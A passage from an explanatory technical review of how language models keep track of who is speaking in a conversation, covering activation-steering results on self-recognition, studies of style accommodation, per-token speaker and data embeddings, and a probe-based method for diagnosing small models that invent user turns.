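To find the signal behind these judgements, they took 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly and computed the average difference between its activations for texts it had written and texts people had written. Cheerful, conversational texts scored highest along the resulting direction, and unpleasant or highly technical ones lowest.

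Adding this direction to the activations in the middle layers, at the right strength, made the model claim to have written every text it was shown, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. Removing the direction at layer 16 reduced its claims of authorship from about 50 percent to under 30 percent. Its answers also changed when Ackerman and Panickssery altered only the activations of the text it was judging, not those at its answer. These interventions give stronger evidence than a probe can, because they show that the model uses the signal.

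These tests separated who wrote a text from the role it appeared under. Every text was in the prompt, so a model that relied only on the header would have denied writing any of them. In a normal conversation, a message's header and style point to the same author. They conflict when a customer pastes in a polished email or copies an earlier answer from the assistant, and a small model that relies on style might then mistake the customer's message for its own.

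A tester can check this without access to activations by using the prepared histories described earlier for counting misattributions. The tester rewrites the user's suggestions in the assistant's style and the assistant's in the user's, then asks the model again who made each one. If the error rate rises sharply, the model has been relying on style to tell the speakers apart.

### Does a model write like the speaker it replaces?

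Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, found behavioural evidence that models follow the roles in a conversation. They tested 16 versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, half of them base models and half chat-tuned, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model read the first five turns of a two-person conversation and took over from the second speaker at turn six. The conversations came from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday dialogues written for learners of English.

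They compared the model's turn with each of the earlier ones on its length, its use of common function words such as pronouns and articles, the names it repeated and the share of its words that were new. Similarity in length is

1 − |a − b| / (a + b),

where a and b are the two lengths. Turns of 10 and 30 words would therefore score 0.5, and turns of equal length would score 1.

On most measures, the model's sixth turn was more like turns two and four, which came from the speaker it had replaced, than like the other speaker's turns. People's sixth turns showed the same pattern. The main exception was names, which the models tended to repeat from the turn just before their own.

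A model could produce this pattern without representing two people. In a radio interview, one person asks questions and the other answers at length, so the model would only need to imitate every second turn. The prompts also contained typed user and assistant labels, which Blevins and colleagues didn't remove or swap, so their results don't show how much the labels contributed. Swapping the labels while keeping the words in order would be a simple way to find out.

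The models also often imitated the other speaker too closely. In 62.5 percent of the comparisons, their turns were significantly closer in length to the previous turn than a person's were, and in 79.2 percent they reused significantly more of its words. Chat-tuned models generally imitated less than base models. Larger models imitated slightly less than smaller ones on most measures, but the trend was not statistically significant. The turn-by-turn results are averages over all sizes in a family, so they don't show that a one-billion-parameter model follows the roles as well as a large one.

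### Marking the speaker on every token

A chat template marks the speaker once, in the header. Three hundred words into a message, the model can identify the speaker only by attending to the header or by carrying the information forward in its activations, where the style of the text can interfere with it. The alternative is to mark the speaker on every token.

Some early dialogue models did this. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019), in *TransferTransfo*, took a model with a word embedding and a position embedding for each token and added a third:

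input = word + position + speaker.

The third embedding has one value for the first person's words, another for the second person's, and another for sentences from the profile of the character the model plays. The model learned these three values during fine-tuning on conversations between people who had each received a short profile. The word "Thursday" would therefore enter the model as a different list of numbers depending on who said it.

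*PLATO* (2019) uses one role embedding for its own utterances and another for the other party's. It also adds an embedding for the turn, counted backwards from the reply. The reply is always turn 0 and the message before it turn −1, so the current turn gets the same turn embedding however long the conversation has lasted.

Wolf and colleagues evaluated their model on a hidden test set. Its perplexity was 16.28, compared with 46.0 for a simpler language model. It picked the real next reply over 19 wrong ones 80.7 percent of the time. The word overlap between its replies and the real ones was 19.5 out of 100.

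None of these measures tests speaker confusion. Wolf and colleagues did not train a version without the speaker embeddings, so any of their other changes, including pretraining on thousands of books, could account for the gains. The wrong replies in the second test came from other conversations, so a model could reject most of them as off topic. A harder test would include a line that the other speaker might say next, and a model that chose it would have mistaken its own role.

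More recent methods apply the same idea to the source of a text. Segment embeddings add a learned list of numbers to each token's embedding to show whether the token comes from, for example, the system message, the user or outside data. ASIDE (Zverev et al., 2025) instead rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. It turns each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a), which preserves the embedding's length and makes it perpendicular to the original. The rotation adds no parameters, but the model has to be fine-tuned to use it. Tests of both methods mainly measure whether a model keeps instructions apart from the material it should work on, so they provide little evidence about models that confuse themselves with the user.

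Marking every token might reduce misattribution, because the model would have a cue to the speaker at every token, not just in a distant header, when the style is misleading. It's less clear that the marks would prevent run-ons, since the software would normally mark everything the model generates as the assistant's. An invented user turn would have a user header but assistant marks throughout. The model would not have seen this combination in training, which might make it less likely to continue the turn, or might only make the turn stranger. A developer could compare the two designs by fine-tuning the same small base model with and without the marks and counting run-ons and misattributions separately.

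### Running the probe on a small model

A small model may invent user turns because it does not correctly track who is speaking, or because it tracks the speaker correctly but fails to end its turn. A role probe and the probability of the end-of-turn token can together distinguish these faults.

The tester needs only the user and assistant roles. Running 250 neutral passages of 1,024 tokens in each role produces 512,000 activations per layer. If each activation has 2,560 numbers, stored in two bytes each, one layer's activations take up about 2.6 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can handle. Ye and colleagues provide a demonstration notebook to start from.

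For the result to mean anything, the tags must come from the model's own template. Many templates allow an assistant turn only after a user turn, so the user copies need the same amount of text in front of them as the assistant copies. The tester should also test the probe on passages kept entirely out of training, because the probe will look better than it is if tokens from the same passage are in both the training and test sets. A good probe should also label tokens accurately in ordinary, correctly tagged conversations.

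It is tempting to apply the probe straight to an invented user turn, but the result would be hard to interpret. The text reads like a user's, so style alone could give it a high Userness. The tester needs sentences that either party could say, such as "Thursday at ten works" in the bicycle shop. Each sentence goes into the same conversation twice, once under a user header and once under an assistant header. Half of the histories should end with a user turn and half with an assistant turn, so that the order of the turns doesn't reveal the role. The measure is the difference

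D = Userness under the user header − Userness under the assistant header,

averaged over a few hundred sentences. If the model follows the header, D will be close to 1. If it relies on style, D will be close to 0, because the style is the same in both versions.

The second measurement is the total probability, after a complete reply, of all the tokens that could end it.

| Average D | Probability of ending a complete reply | Likely explanation |
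|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model knows who is speaking and when to stop; check the software's stop condition |
| High | Low | The model knows who is speaking but has not learned to stop |
| Low | High | The model stops properly but may not follow the headers; test for wrong-party answers and misattribution |
| Low | Low | The model may have both faults, or the probe may have failed |

The second row identifies a model that "knows but does not stop". The evidence for a model that "does not know" is weaker, because a low D could also mean that the header's signal is somewhere a linear probe can't read it. The tester should check whether the probe still works on neutral passages, then ask the model who said the sentence. If the model answers correctly under both headers, it has the information and the probe missed it.

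A model can hold information about the speaker that it doesn't use, as BlenderBot did, so a high D doesn't show that the model uses that information. To check, the tester can use Ackerman and Panickssery's method to add the probe's user direction to the activations of the ambiguous sentence. If the model then attributes the sentence to the user more often, and random directions of the same size have no such effect, it is using that information.

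Comparing D before and after a repair can also separate the two faults. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on replies that all have their end tokens, and the probability of ending a complete reply rises from 0.30 to 0.99. The developer has to retrain the probe, because fine-tuning changes the activations. If D stays at 0.9, the run-ons were a failure to stop. If D rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the training also changed how the model follows the speakers, and the developer should check whether the model now makes fewer misattributions.
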